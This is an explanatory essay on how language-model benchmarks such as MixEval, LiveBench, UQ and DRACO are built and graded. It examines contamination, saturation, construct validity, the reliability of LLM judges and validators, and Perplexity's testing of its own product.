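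These correlations also depend on including weak models. The models ranged from MPT-7B-Chat, which scored 44% on MixEval, to GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 89%. For Arena's ten highest-rated models, the paper's scores give a correlation with Arena of 0.92 for MixEval-Hard but only 0.66 for MixEval. How answers are graded may matter more among these models, which differ less in ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, ranked second on Arena but sixth on MixEval, perhaps because voters liked its style or because it was better at tasks MixEval leaves out.

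A test can disagree with Arena and still measure what it was designed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs that a group of tests measures a particular ability. Their scores should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). MBPP has a correlation of 0.83 with HumanEval, another set of short programming tasks, and 0.28 with Arena, which is roughly what we'd expect from a test meant to measure programming rather than which chatbot people prefer.

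### LiveBench: new questions with objective answers

*LiveBench*, released in June 2024 as well, also uses answer keys, but it replaces the questions and uses no user queries. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) built its 18 tasks from recent mathematics competitions, programming contests, news articles, film synopses and public datasets. The tasks fall into six categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following.

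The material is new, but a program can still grade the answers. In one task, the program adds misspellings to the abstract of a recent research paper, and the model has to fix them without changing anything else. The original abstract is the answer key. Other tasks are harder versions of old ones, such as zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who has which hobby or nationality.

Each update is meant to replace about a sixth of the roughly 1,000 questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole test should change in about six months. The newest questions stay private for a month. After the first two updates, the ranking was almost unchanged (correlation above 0.997), while average scores had fallen by about 1.2%. To keep the work manageable, the team planned to limit the leaderboard to about 50 models, each answering only 200 questions a month.

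White and colleagues chose to grade with answer keys because they think LLM judges and human voters are unreliable on hard questions. They tested the claim about LLM judges by having GPT-4 Turbo grade answers to competition problems and zebra puzzles without seeing the key. The answers came from GPT-4 Turbo itself and Claude 3 Opus.

| | GPT-4 Turbo's answers: correct | Judge's error rate | Claude 3 Opus's answers: correct | Judge's error rate |
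|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 12 (US competition) | 54% | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| SMC (UK competition) | 71% | 35% | 59% | 29% |
| AIME (harder US competition) | 14% | 21% | 7% | 10% |
| Zebra puzzles | 38% | 42% | 34% | 46% |

The low error rates on AIME are misleading. Only 14% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers were correct, so a judge that rejected every answer would have been wrong 14% of the time, compared with 21% for the real judge. Rejecting every answer would also have produced fewer errors on the zebra puzzles. Some of the judge's errors there came from accepting wrong solutions, since it accepted 68% of GPT-4 Turbo's solutions when only 38% were correct.

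The researchers call this experiment preliminary. GPT-4 Turbo is now old, and a current judge would do far better on these questions. But the argument still applies to questions the current judge can't solve, unless their answers are easy to check. A benchmark that compares the strongest models needs questions this hard.

The case against human voters relies more on other people's research. White and colleagues point out that judging complex mathematics or code takes a lot of work, that human annotators often disagree or make mistakes, and that tone and formatting influence votes. They suspect that Gemini 1.5 did better on Arena than on LiveBench because people liked its style, but they didn't test this. Someone who asks for a difficult proof may not be able to tell which of two proofs is valid. But most Arena visitors don't make such requests, and they are well able to choose between, for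 example, two birthday poems.

LiveBench can't grade poems. Its paper gives a travel guide to Hawaii as an example of a request the benchmark can't include. The instruction-following tasks come closest to everyday writing. For example, a model might have to summarise a *Guardian* article in a set number of words. But the program checks only whether the model followed the instructions, so a bad summary of the right length gets full marks.

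Even so, LiveBench's scores had a correlation of 0.91 with Arena's. This isn't strictly comparable with MixEval's 0.93, because the two teams used different models and LiveBench's figure compares scores instead of ranks. But LiveBench's result suggests that a test can predict Arena's ranking of a broad range of models without using any chatbot users' requests.

LiveBench's new questions limit contamination much better than MixEval's resampled ones, but they don't eliminate it. About five-sixths of the questions are public at any time, and a competition problem may be online with its solution before LiveBench adapts it. The researchers reword the competition questions and reorder their options, which prevents simple recall, but a model that has learned the solution may still have an advantage. The format of each task also stays the same, so developers could train models on old questions or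 generate thousands of similar ones.

LiveBench has lasted longer as a live benchmark than Arena-Hard or WildBench. In May 2026, *Position* (2026) used recent leaderboard updates covering 58 models and 21 tasks in seven categories, up from six at the start. It still describes LiveBench as replacing all its questions about every six months. Much of the difference in how long the benchmarks have lasted is probably because LiveBench's questions are easier to replace, since a program can produce new misspellings or zebra puzzles in seconds and nobody has to review them for privacy.

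### Saturation is a different problem

A saturated benchmark, with the top scores clustered near the maximum, can no longer tell the best models apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, studied how common this is. They chose 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that appeared in at least five reports by major developers, and recorded the scores of the top five models on each. Their saturation index is

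$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\mathrm{SE}},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_5$ are the best and fifth-best scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when it is large.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. But the researchers calculated the standard error as if a test with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the top model scores 90% on a test of 2,500 questions and the fifth scores 87%. The ordinary standard error of the difference is 0.9 points, so the gap is real. Using the square root, 50 questions, raises the standard error to 6.4 points and gives an index of 0.80, which counts as high saturation. When the researchers used the full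 number of questions, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

Most surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate for private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The data also cover scores at only one time, so they don't show how quickly each test saturated. The finding is a good reason not to assume that secrecy will keep a test useful, but it doesn't show that secrecy makes no difference.

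A benchmark's age and its number of questions predicted saturation best. Part of the effect of size comes from how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce the standard error and lower the index. The effect of age was modest. Of the benchmarks released in the previous two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and this trend wasn't statistically significant by itself.

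Even if we knew how often private tests saturate, we would learn little about whether they prevent contamination. A secret test of simple arithmetic would saturate immediately because every good model can do arithmetic, even though no questions had leaked and the scores were accurate. Conversely, if leaks of a tenth of the questions raised a model's score from 60% to 63.5%, the score would be wrong, but the model would be far from saturating the test. Akhtar and colleagues make the related point that saturation is welcome when it means models have mastered the task.

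Contamination and saturation also need different remedies. Fresh questions of the same difficulty address contamination, but the top models will still score near the maximum. Harder questions separate the models again, though they can also end up in training data. LiveBench tries to address both problems by replacing its oldest and easiest tasks. MixEval-Hard addresses only saturation. The top models scored about 88% on MixEval and no more than 65% on the hard subset, but every question in the subset was still old and public.

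### What academic tests measure poorly, and what they do well

A test can measure the wrong thing even if it is free of leaks and far from saturated. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences.

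The review found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while about 41% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, almost half used a contested definition. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. The reviewers didn't always agree with each other, and the review leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, so the exact percentages matter less than the general pattern.

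Many benchmarks also use whatever questions are easiest to get. The review gives the example of AIME, which doesn't allow calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles awkward numbers. MixEval corrects the balance between subjects, but it can't fix flaws like this because it reuses existing questions unchanged. Bean and colleagues recommend writing new questions instead of reusing old ones, partly because reused questions are more likely to be in training data.

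Real queries don't automatically have better construct validity, and the prompts in Arena and Arena-Hard are skewed in their own ways. A company that wants to know whether a model can do arithmetic will learn more from GSM8K, which, according to the review, is a generally valid test of school mathematics.

Static academic tests also have the advantage of known answers, so a low score means the model got things wrong, not that a voter or judge disliked its style. Anyone can find and correct a mistake in the answer key, such as the one about Elizabeth Taylor's divorces, but nobody can check a vote on Arena that way.

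Results on academic tests are also easier to reproduce. Two laboratories that run the same model on MMLU with the same instructions should get nearly the same score, and any difference must come from the model or the set-up. On Arena-Hard, rerunning the judge on identical answers changed the result for a fifth of the prompts.

An unchanged test also allows comparisons over time. A researcher can compare a new model's score with one from 2023 without rerunning the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn. With LiveBench, the researcher has to run the old model on the new questions. But on a static test, the newer model has had more chances to train on the questions. Because the format and answers are fixed, researchers can measure how much this matters by writing new questions of the same kind and testing models on both sets. Bean and colleagues cite a study that did this for GSM8K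 and found that scores dropped significantly on the new questions, which they attribute to contamination.

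## UQ: questions that nobody had answered

MixEval and LiveBench grade answers against a key, which can leak into training data. UQ (short for "Unsolved Questions"), released in August 2025, avoids this by using 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects from mathematics to mythology. The questions are public, so a model may well have seen them in training, but there were no answers for it to copy.

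The questions in *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) are real user queries, since each was asked by someone who wanted to know the answer. The paper argues that exams can be made hard only by making them artificial, while everyday queries are realistic but mostly easy. An unsolved question can be both hard and realistic, but it has no known answer to check a model's answer against.

### From three million questions to 500

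The researchers started with the unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites and reduced them in three stages.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| All unanswered questions | About 3,000,000 |
| Rules on age, views and votes | 33,916 |
| Filtering by language models | 7,685 |
| Human review | 500 |

To qualify, a question had to be at least two years old and have no answers, accepted or not. It also had to rank in the top tenth of its site's unanswered questions by votes and meet minimums that varied by site, from 200 to 2,000 views and from 5 to 75 net votes. The aim was to find questions that many people had read and failed to answer. UQ also excluded questions with images, as well as questions with "why" in the title, whose answers might be a matter of opinion.

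Next, GPT-4o tried to answer each remaining question, and OpenAI's o4-mini assessed both the question and the answer. A question passed this stage only if o4-mini consistently rated it as clear, solvable in principle and objectively checkable. On average, o4-mini also had to estimate at most a 40% chance that GPT-4o's answer was correct and at most a 70% chance that experts could solve the question.

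The last stage involved less human judgment than its name suggests. More than 400 of the 500 questions came from nine large sites, where the researchers mostly took the questions with the most votes. These included the top 200 from MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians. For most of the smaller sites, the researchers chose questions by hand.

One of the hand-picked questions was when and where people first built an overland road from Sweden to Finland. The asker knew of the old post road, which crossed the sea by way of the Åland islands, and had searched Wikipedia's articles on both countries' roads for a land route. After other users commented that "road" could mean almost anything a few centuries ago, the asker specified that the route had to be deliberately built or developed for regional travel, so a hunting track that slowly grew into a road wouldn't count.

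### Checking answers without a key

Judging an answer may be easier than producing one. It can take years to remember the title of a half-forgotten novel, but only a minute to confirm it from a plot summary. Nie and colleagues tested this idea on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, with known answers. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% of them correctly, but judged other models' answers correctly about 65% of the time. Accuracy also rose faster for judging than for answering as models got stronger.

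The comparison makes the judges look better than they are because most of the answers were wrong, as in LiveBench's experiment with GPT-4 Turbo. In the paper's main test of its judging methods, about 13% of the answers were correct, so rejecting every answer would have been right about 87% of the time, more often than any method tested. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is a more useful measure.

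Nie and colleagues call their automatic judges validators, because they are meant to weed out wrong answers, not to prove that an answer is right. The main one uses o3 in three stages:

1. It infers the question from the answer alone and compares this with the real question, to catch answers that miss the point.
2. It looks for mistakes in facts, calculations and logic.
3. It decides whether the answer is correct and complete.

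At each stage, o3 gives three verdicts, and an answer passes only if all three are favourable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer to the road question placed the route around the northern end of the Gulf of Bothnia, through Tornio, and dated it loosely to the 17th and 18th centuries. The answer passed the first two stages but failed the third because it gave no firm date or sources.

| Validator | Precision | Share of correct answers accepted |
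|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 13% | 91% |
| o3, simple prompt | 21% | 78% |
| o3, three stages | 31% | 34% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three stages, both must accept | 40% | 25% |

With a simple prompt, Claude accepted almost every answer, so its precision was no better than picking answers at random. The two-model validator had the highest precision, but 24 of the 40 answers it accepted were wrong, and it rejected 49 of the 65 correct ones.

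These figures come from exam questions. Precision is likely to be lower on UQ, even if the validator works equally well there, because a smaller share of the answers are likely to be correct. The three-stage o3 validator accepted about 34% of correct answers and 11% of wrong ones. If a model answered all 500 UQ questions and got ten right, the validator would accept about three of the ten correct answers and about 56 of the 490 wrong ones, so its precision would be roughly 6%.

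Validators are also a poor basis for a ranking. When the researchers ranked five models with each of six validators, four of the models came first at least once. UQ therefore ranks models only by answers that people have confirmed.

A program can check answers to some mathematical questions. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) describes several benchmarks of open problems that work this way, including Formal Conjectures, whose problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. No program can check an answer to the question of when Sweden got its road to Finland, so UQ would lose much of its variety if it relied on such checks.

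### Ten solved questions

In UQ, an expert or the original asker makes the final check of an answer. By September 2025, 144 of the 500 questions had at least one answer that passed the o3 validator. People had checked answers to 91 of those questions and found correct answers to ten.

| Model | Answers that passed the validator | Checked by people | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | 75 | 46 | 4 |
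| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 10 | 3 |
| o4-mini | 25 | 14 | 2 |
| o3 | 44 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 11 because two models solved the same question. About 10% of the checked answers were correct, well below the validator's 31% precision on exam questions. The unchecked answers may include a higher share of correct ones, because it is easier to show that an answer is wrong than that it is right. Models often cited references that don't exist. The validator missed these because it wasn't built to search the web.

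The paper reproduces four of the ten successes and labels two of those four as borderline. In one, the question already contained the value of a difficult integral, and the asker wanted a more elementary way to calculate it. In the other, the asker started with the fractions, added every real number that solves a certain kind of equation built from them, and repeated the process with the enlarged set. The asker wanted to know whether the set keeps growing forever. o3-pro answered that nobody knows, though an unproved conjecture would imply that it does. The asker thought this answer was correct.

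But reviewers rejected answers to two computer science questions partly because the answers amounted to saying that nobody knows. That may be the most accurate answer to a question that really is open, and UQ evidently had no consistent rule for whether to accept it.

A third success, by DeepSeek R1, is partly wrong. The question concerns a table of random numbers in which each row is multiplied by a fixed factor. QR decomposition, a standard method, turns the columns into perpendicular vectors of length one, and the asker wanted the probability distribution of those vectors. DeepSeek's formula is right for a table with one column, but not for two or more, because it gives the first two vectors the same distribution. If one row's factor is far larger than the others, the first vector will point almost exactly along that row's axis, and the second can't, because it has to be perpendicular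 to the first. The asker had approved the answer after a first look, and a co-author of the paper with graduate training in mathematics also judged it correct.

In June 2026, the leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* page still showed ten solved questions, credited to the same models. It had added GPT-5, which passed the validator on 88 questions, more than any other model, but had no confirmed solutions. If a tenth of those answers are correct, the same share as among the answers checked in 2025, GPT-5 has solved about nine questions and should rank first.

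The bottleneck is probably a shortage of people to check answers. UQ's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page shows that at least ten of that model's 25 validated answers were still waiting for human review in June 2026, over ten months after the model wrote them. UQ's total is also a poor guide to what current models could do with its questions, because all nine models on the leaderboard date from 2025 and newer ones can do much more. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026, AI had solved five of the 49 open problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, without human help, and people working with AI had solved another five.

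### How the answers get out

UQ excludes questions with posted answers but not those with comments, and comments can contain most of an answer. The person who asked about the growing set of numbers told the researchers that much of o3-pro's answer reflected points already made in comments under the question and its duplicates on MathOverflow. Those comments could have been in o3-pro's training data, in which case its answer was a good summary rather than a discovery.

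An answer may also exist under a name the asker doesn't know. The one-column formula that DeepSeek R1 got right is called the angular central Gaussian distribution, and the model cited a 1987 journal article about it. Another user remembered a comic about astronauts on Jupiter's moon Europa and a tyrannical computer called Aries. A person eventually identified it as a *Jeff Hawke* story from 1971, using a plot summary on a website. Many of UQ's 35 science fiction questions are requests for a forgotten title, and those answers have been in print since the stories came out.

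Testing models can make an answer public. Another science fiction question describes a story in which a man wakes from suspended animation to find that American society has collapsed. o3-pro suggested Wilson Tucker's 1970 novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. The researchers posted this on Stack Exchange, which bans AI-generated answers, and the post soon disappeared. Then a person posted the same title, citing the model's answer, and the asker accepted it. UQ still counts o3-pro's attempt as incorrect because the model invented details such as the book's length. A later model trained on the accepted answer could get the question right.

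If the benchmark succeeds, its protection is bound to end this way. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests models on open mathematical conjectures, says that solutions can't leak into training data "at least until they are solved." Solutions can come quickly. Two of the problems in *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* were solved, and the solutions published, while the paper was still in preparation.

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, measured how much published solutions help AI agents. They collected 110 mathematical problems that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved, then tested seven agents on 40 of them. No agent solved more than seven without web access, but the best solved 27 with it, nearly always by fetching the published solution. Cutting off web access prevents this search-time leakage, but a model trained after a solution was published can still benefit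 from it.

Comparing dates isn't enough either. For 55 of the 110 problems, the published solution credits an AI system with the key mathematics. Yao and colleagues point out that a model from the same line as that system has in effect seen the solution, so they exclude such problems when testing that model.

UQ has no comparable safeguard. Its site publishes the models' answers, including the correct ones, and the researchers hope to post confirmed solutions on Stack Exchange where the rules allow it. This helps the people who asked, but it turns each solved question into an ordinary static test item with a public answer. Nie and colleagues suggested releasing a new version once people had confirmed solutions to at least 20% of the questions (100 of them). People confirmed only ten in the first year, so reaching that threshold could take many years, even if models have solved far more. The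 researchers could easily find replacements, since they have thousands of candidates left over from the second stage of filtering.

Another option is to keep the answer key secret. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, took ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published. They released the questions with the answers encrypted, then posted the solutions on 13 February 2026. Graders could compare a model's proof with a known one, which UQ's reviewers can't do. But the test was only safe from contamination for a short time, and each new round needs mathematicians willing to hold back results.

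### Hard, neglected or badly posed

A question can stay unanswered for years because it is hard or because the right person never saw it. The votes and views that UQ requires make neglect less likely but don't rule it out. Before the language models filtered the questions, o4-mini estimated that GPT-4o's answers had an average 51% chance of being correct and that experts had an average 78% chance of solving the questions. After filtering, the averages were 14% and 32%. The estimates are probably too high, since models tend to overrate answers, but those from before filtering suggest that many of the unfiltered questions had been overlooked.

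Some of the remaining questions have had attention. One, on UQ's *All Questions* page, is whether a four-dimensional spacecraft with a single fixed thruster could reach any rotational velocity. The asker had offered four bounties for an answer on one Stack Exchange site before trying another site.

Checking that a question is open is difficult even in mathematics, where people keep careful records. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) collected conjectures from recent papers and used a small model to select those still open. When a stronger model rechecked 2,261 of them, it rejected 337, or 15%. Some conjectures were also badly worded, so models found trivial counterexamples, such as a network with only one point, that the mathematicians had probably meant to exclude. A model can "solve" a question like this without telling the asker anything useful. UQ's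 clarity filter should remove some of these questions, but it relies on o4-mini detecting what is missing.

The selection also makes UQ's questions unlike those people usually ask language models. After the first stage, 8,994 questions were about technology, the category that includes Stack Overflow, where programmers ask for help. The language-model filter removed over 98% of these, compared with 71% of the science questions. Of the 500 questions in the final set, 349 come from three sites, two for mathematics and one for theoretical computer science. Only 21 come from Stack Overflow, although programming is a common subject on Arena.

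This follows from the design, because a request that a competent person can handle in ten minutes rarely goes unanswered for two years, and most requests to chatbots are of that kind. Many everyday requests would also fail UQ's requirement for an objective answer. Nie and colleagues don't claim that their questions are representative even of unsolved questions. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff would learn little from UQ, but a mathematician who wants help with a stubborn problem might learn more from it than from WildBench, provided somebody checks the answers.

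## DRACO: rewriting private research requests for public release

DRACO ("Deep Research Accuracy, Completeness, and Objectivity") was released in February 2026. It started with private requests to Perplexity, an AI search company, whereas UQ used questions that were already on public websites. Perplexity had language models rewrite the requests so that it could publish them without exposing the people who wrote them. The rewriting changed the requests' wording and, for many of them, what they asked for.

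People had sent these requests to Perplexity Deep Research. A deep research system breaks a complex question into parts, searches the web many times and writes a report with citations. According to *DeepResearch Bench*, a similar benchmark with 100 expert-written tasks, such systems can do hours of desk research in minutes.

Their reports are hard to grade because one report may make dozens of claims, and two good reports on the same question can contain different information. A grader has to check whether the claims are true, whether the sources support them and whether anything important is missing.

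### From complaints to tasks

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, built the tasks in five steps:

1. They took a random sample of 1,000 difficult English requests from September and October 2025. A request counted as difficult if the user gave the response a thumbs-down or reacted negatively afterwards.
2. A language model removed identifying details and made the requests less ambiguous. No human analyst saw the originals.
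3. A language model added details and broadened the requests.
4. A language model kept only tasks that were challenging, had a limited scope and had clear enough criteria for experts to agree on what makes a good answer. The paper doesn't report how many passed.
5. The researchers sampled 100 of these tasks to match the mix of subjects on Perplexity Deep Research, and in-house experts reviewed them.

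The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Deep Research Race Has a New Leaderboard* describes the sampled requests as the kind that AI systems struggle with. But user dissatisfaction is a rough measure of difficulty. A user may dislike a report because the request was vague or the answer was unwelcome. The sample also misses reports with errors that nobody noticed, and such errors are among the most harmful a research tool can make.

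### One request before and after

Zhong and colleagues publish ten examples of the third step. The "before" versions had already been through the second step, so they aren't the users' own words. In one example, a freelancer wanted advice on tax-efficient investing.

| | Before the additions | After the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Person | A freelancer with an irregular income | A 42-year-old freelance graphic designer in Toronto who earns 95,000 Canadian dollars a year and has children aged 8 and 11 |
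| Accounts | Retirement and education | Four Canadian types: individual retirement, spousal retirement, education and tax-free savings |
| Questions | How to divide the money, and whether to contribute early or gradually | The same, plus how much to save each month and which strategy gives the most after-tax wealth by 2032 |
| Constraints | None | Keep six months' expenses in an emergency fund |

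Since the "before" version mentions neither Toronto nor the children's ages, a model presumably invented them. This protects the freelancer's privacy because the details don't describe a real person. But the new version asks for a comparison of individual and spousal retirement accounts without giving the spouse's income, which matters a great deal to the choice. A good adviser would ask about it. A system can't earn credit for asking, because DRACO tests only a single reply, a limitation that Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

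Other additions specify the format of the report or the sources to use, or extend the request to more years, companies or countries. For instance, a question about the chief executive's pay at Google becomes a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple. Some requests barely change. One user asked who designed the treehouses in a 2008 exhibition at Longwood Gardens, and the final request is for the same information.

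One test of whether a rewritten request is still a real query is whether a perfect answer to it would satisfy the original user. The person asking about treehouses would be satisfied, but the freelancer might live in another country and have one child, which would make much of the report useless. Tasks like the freelancer's are better described as synthetic tasks based on real queries, because they keep the request's subject and general purpose but a model wrote many of the requirements.

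Zhong and colleagues argue that the additions reflect what users implicitly wanted. They chose these types because requests on Perplexity tended to go better when users gave more context and a well-defined scope. They concede that the additions may make tasks too specific and reduce the natural variety of requests. If some requests failed because they were vague, adding context also removes what made them difficult. The final tasks may be hard mainly because of the extra comparisons and requirements.

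### What new wording does for contamination

Rewriting the requests protects privacy more than it prevents contamination. The originals were private, so a web crawler was unlikely to have collected them. Perplexity had them, and some may have reached other companies because its product runs on outside models such as Claude. Experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that if a developer had trained a model on an original request, paraphrasing the request might not remove the model's advantage.

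Changing the information requested protects against contamination better than changing only the wording. A model trained on a report about Google's chief executive still has to find the figures for Meta and Apple. But rewriting can protect only against leaks from before the release. Once Perplexity published the new versions, developers could collect them from the web.

### How experts wrote the rubrics

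Perplexity worked on the rubrics with The LLM Data Company and 26 experts, including medical professionals, lawyers and financial analysts. For each task, one expert spent 45 to 60 minutes drafting a rubric with a language model's help, and a second expert reviewed it. Perplexity Deep Research then attempted the task. If it scored above 90%, the researchers considered the task too easy or the rubric too lenient and sent the task back to the first expert. This happened to about 45% of the tasks. Two more experts made a final check and returned about 10% of the rubrics.

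The finished rubrics have about 39 criteria each, in four dimensions.

| Dimension | Criteria per task | What they cover | Best system's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | Specific claims that the report should get right | 67.9% |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | Combining sources, explaining trade-offs and giving useful guidance | 73.1% |
| Presentation quality | 5.6 | Clear structure, precise terms and an objective tone | 90.3% |
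| Citation quality | 4.8 | Citing primary sources | 64.6% |

An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. Of the 3,934 criteria, 415 describe errors and have negative weights, so a report loses points for "meeting" them. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, the score for a task is

$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_{\text{met}} w_i}{\sum_{w_i>0} w_i}\right)\right) \times 100\% .$$

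A criterion can add at most 20 points to the numerator. Errors outside medicine typically subtract 10 to 25 points, while harmful clinical guidance subtracts 50 and the most dangerous medical recommendations subtract 500.

Suppose a medical task has 40 criteria, whose positive weights add to 300. A report that earns 240 points and makes no listed errors scores 80%. An error worth −25 would lower the score to 215/300, or about 72%. An error worth −500 would instead bring the total to −260, which is scored as zero. Zhong and colleagues also report a pass rate that ignores the weights, which either error would lower by only 2.5 percentage points.

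Heavy penalties make sense for dangerous advice, but they let a single judgment by a language model change the score a lot. A false claim that no criterion covers does not lower the score. The rubrics may also become outdated, because the systems search the current web while the experts wrote their criteria in late 2025 or early 2026. A report that gives a camera's current price could be marked wrong for not giving the old one.

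### Results under three judges

The paper tests five deep research systems and two ordinary models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which were given web search and code execution. The researchers used Gemini 3 Pro as the main judge and also graded the reports with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 70.5% | 75.5% | 50.4% |
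| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.5) | 67.2% | 70.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 70.1% | 42.7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 61.4% | 37.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 52.1% | 49.4% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 58.7% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 41.9% | 41.7% | 25.3% |

A DRACO score means little without the name of the judge, since the same reports can score up to 27 points higher with one judge than with another. The ranking of the top four systems was stable across judges, but the full ranking was not, although Zhong and colleagues say it was. OpenAI's o3 system beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points with Gemini as the judge and lost by 9.3 with Claude Sonnet. Switching from Gemini to Sonnet also raised the scores of the two plain Claude models by 10 and 12 points, while no other system gained more than 5. Sonnet may favour reports by other Claude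 models, or the two judges may just differ in what they score highly.

The paper gives standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points for the overall scores. These cover only the variation from grading the same reports five times, not the uncertainty from the choice of these 100 tasks, which is probably much larger. That uncertainty matters most for the results by subject, because each subject has only ten tasks on average. In law, for example, Perplexity led Claude Opus 4.6 by only 1.6 points.

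### Perplexity tested its own product

Perplexity supplied the requests, ran the tests and came first in all ten subjects. Nine of the paper's ten authors worked there; the other, Jeremy Yang, is at Harvard Business School. TestingCatalog's *Perplexity launches advanced deep research for Max users* reports that the company released the benchmark alongside an upgrade to the product. The paper doesn't discuss this conflict of interest, but the use of outside experts, a Google model as the main judge and the publication of the tasks provide some protection against bias.

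Sampling from Perplexity's failures should, if anything, have lowered Perplexity's scores. Suppose that two systems each fail on 30% of requests, and that their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of the first system's failures, the first would do badly and the second would still fail about 30% of the time. Systems that share the first one's models or search sources would also do badly. The 90% rule also worked against Perplexity, because the experts revised rubrics only when Perplexity's product did well on them.

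This makes Perplexity's lead only somewhat more impressive, because the company tested a newer version of its product than the one that had disappointed users, and companies naturally study complaints when improving a product. There is no evidence that Perplexity tuned the product to these tasks, but the additions may have helped it, since they were modelled on requests that had gone well on Perplexity.

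The choice of competitors is a bigger concern. Perplexity's best entry used Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, while OpenAI's two systems dated from June 2025. Zhong and colleagues did use the latest public versions, but beating them doesn't show that Perplexity's method is better. The most useful comparison is between Perplexity with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.6 by itself, because both use the same model. Perplexity led by 5 to 11 points, depending on the judge. The researchers credit the way their product organises the work, which is plausible, but they also set up the plain model's runs, so an independent test would be more convincing.

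### Scores since the release

Perplexity published both the tasks and the rubrics. They would now be difficult to remove from the web, because AlphaNeural lists a copy under another account. The rubrics are more useful than the tasks to anyone who wants a higher score, because they list the facts and sources the judge will look for. Developers already train models with rubrics, and *Dr.Credit* (2026) presents a way to train deep research agents with them. It isn't known whether anyone has trained on DRACO's rubrics.

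Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard last updated on 23 June, collects published scores and lists the judge for each. MiniMax is a Chinese AI company, and OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models.

| System | Tester | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | Perplexity | Gemini 3 Pro | 70.5% |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% |
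| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenRouter | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | OpenRouter | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.3% (93 tasks) |

The best published score rose by about 16 points in four months, but much of this could be due to a change of judge. Gemini 3 Pro, the original judge, is no longer available, so Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade Mythos 5 and warns that the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with the paper's. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 21.6 points higher in Anthropic's test than in OpenRouter's, though the two companies may also have run the model differently.

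The 8.7-point rise from Claude Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5 is better evidence of progress, because the tester and judge stayed the same. Most of the rise probably reflects better models, but nobody has ruled out contamination. The models also search the web during the test, and the rubrics are now available online. When Anthropic tests models with web access on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocks sites known to discuss the questions, but it describes no such precaution for DRACO.

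Anthropic also changed how it collects the reports. It used to have models mark the start and end of a report with tags, but at high reasoning effort they sometimes omitted the tags, and complete reports were scored as empty. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic had the model save its report as a file instead, which fixed the problem.

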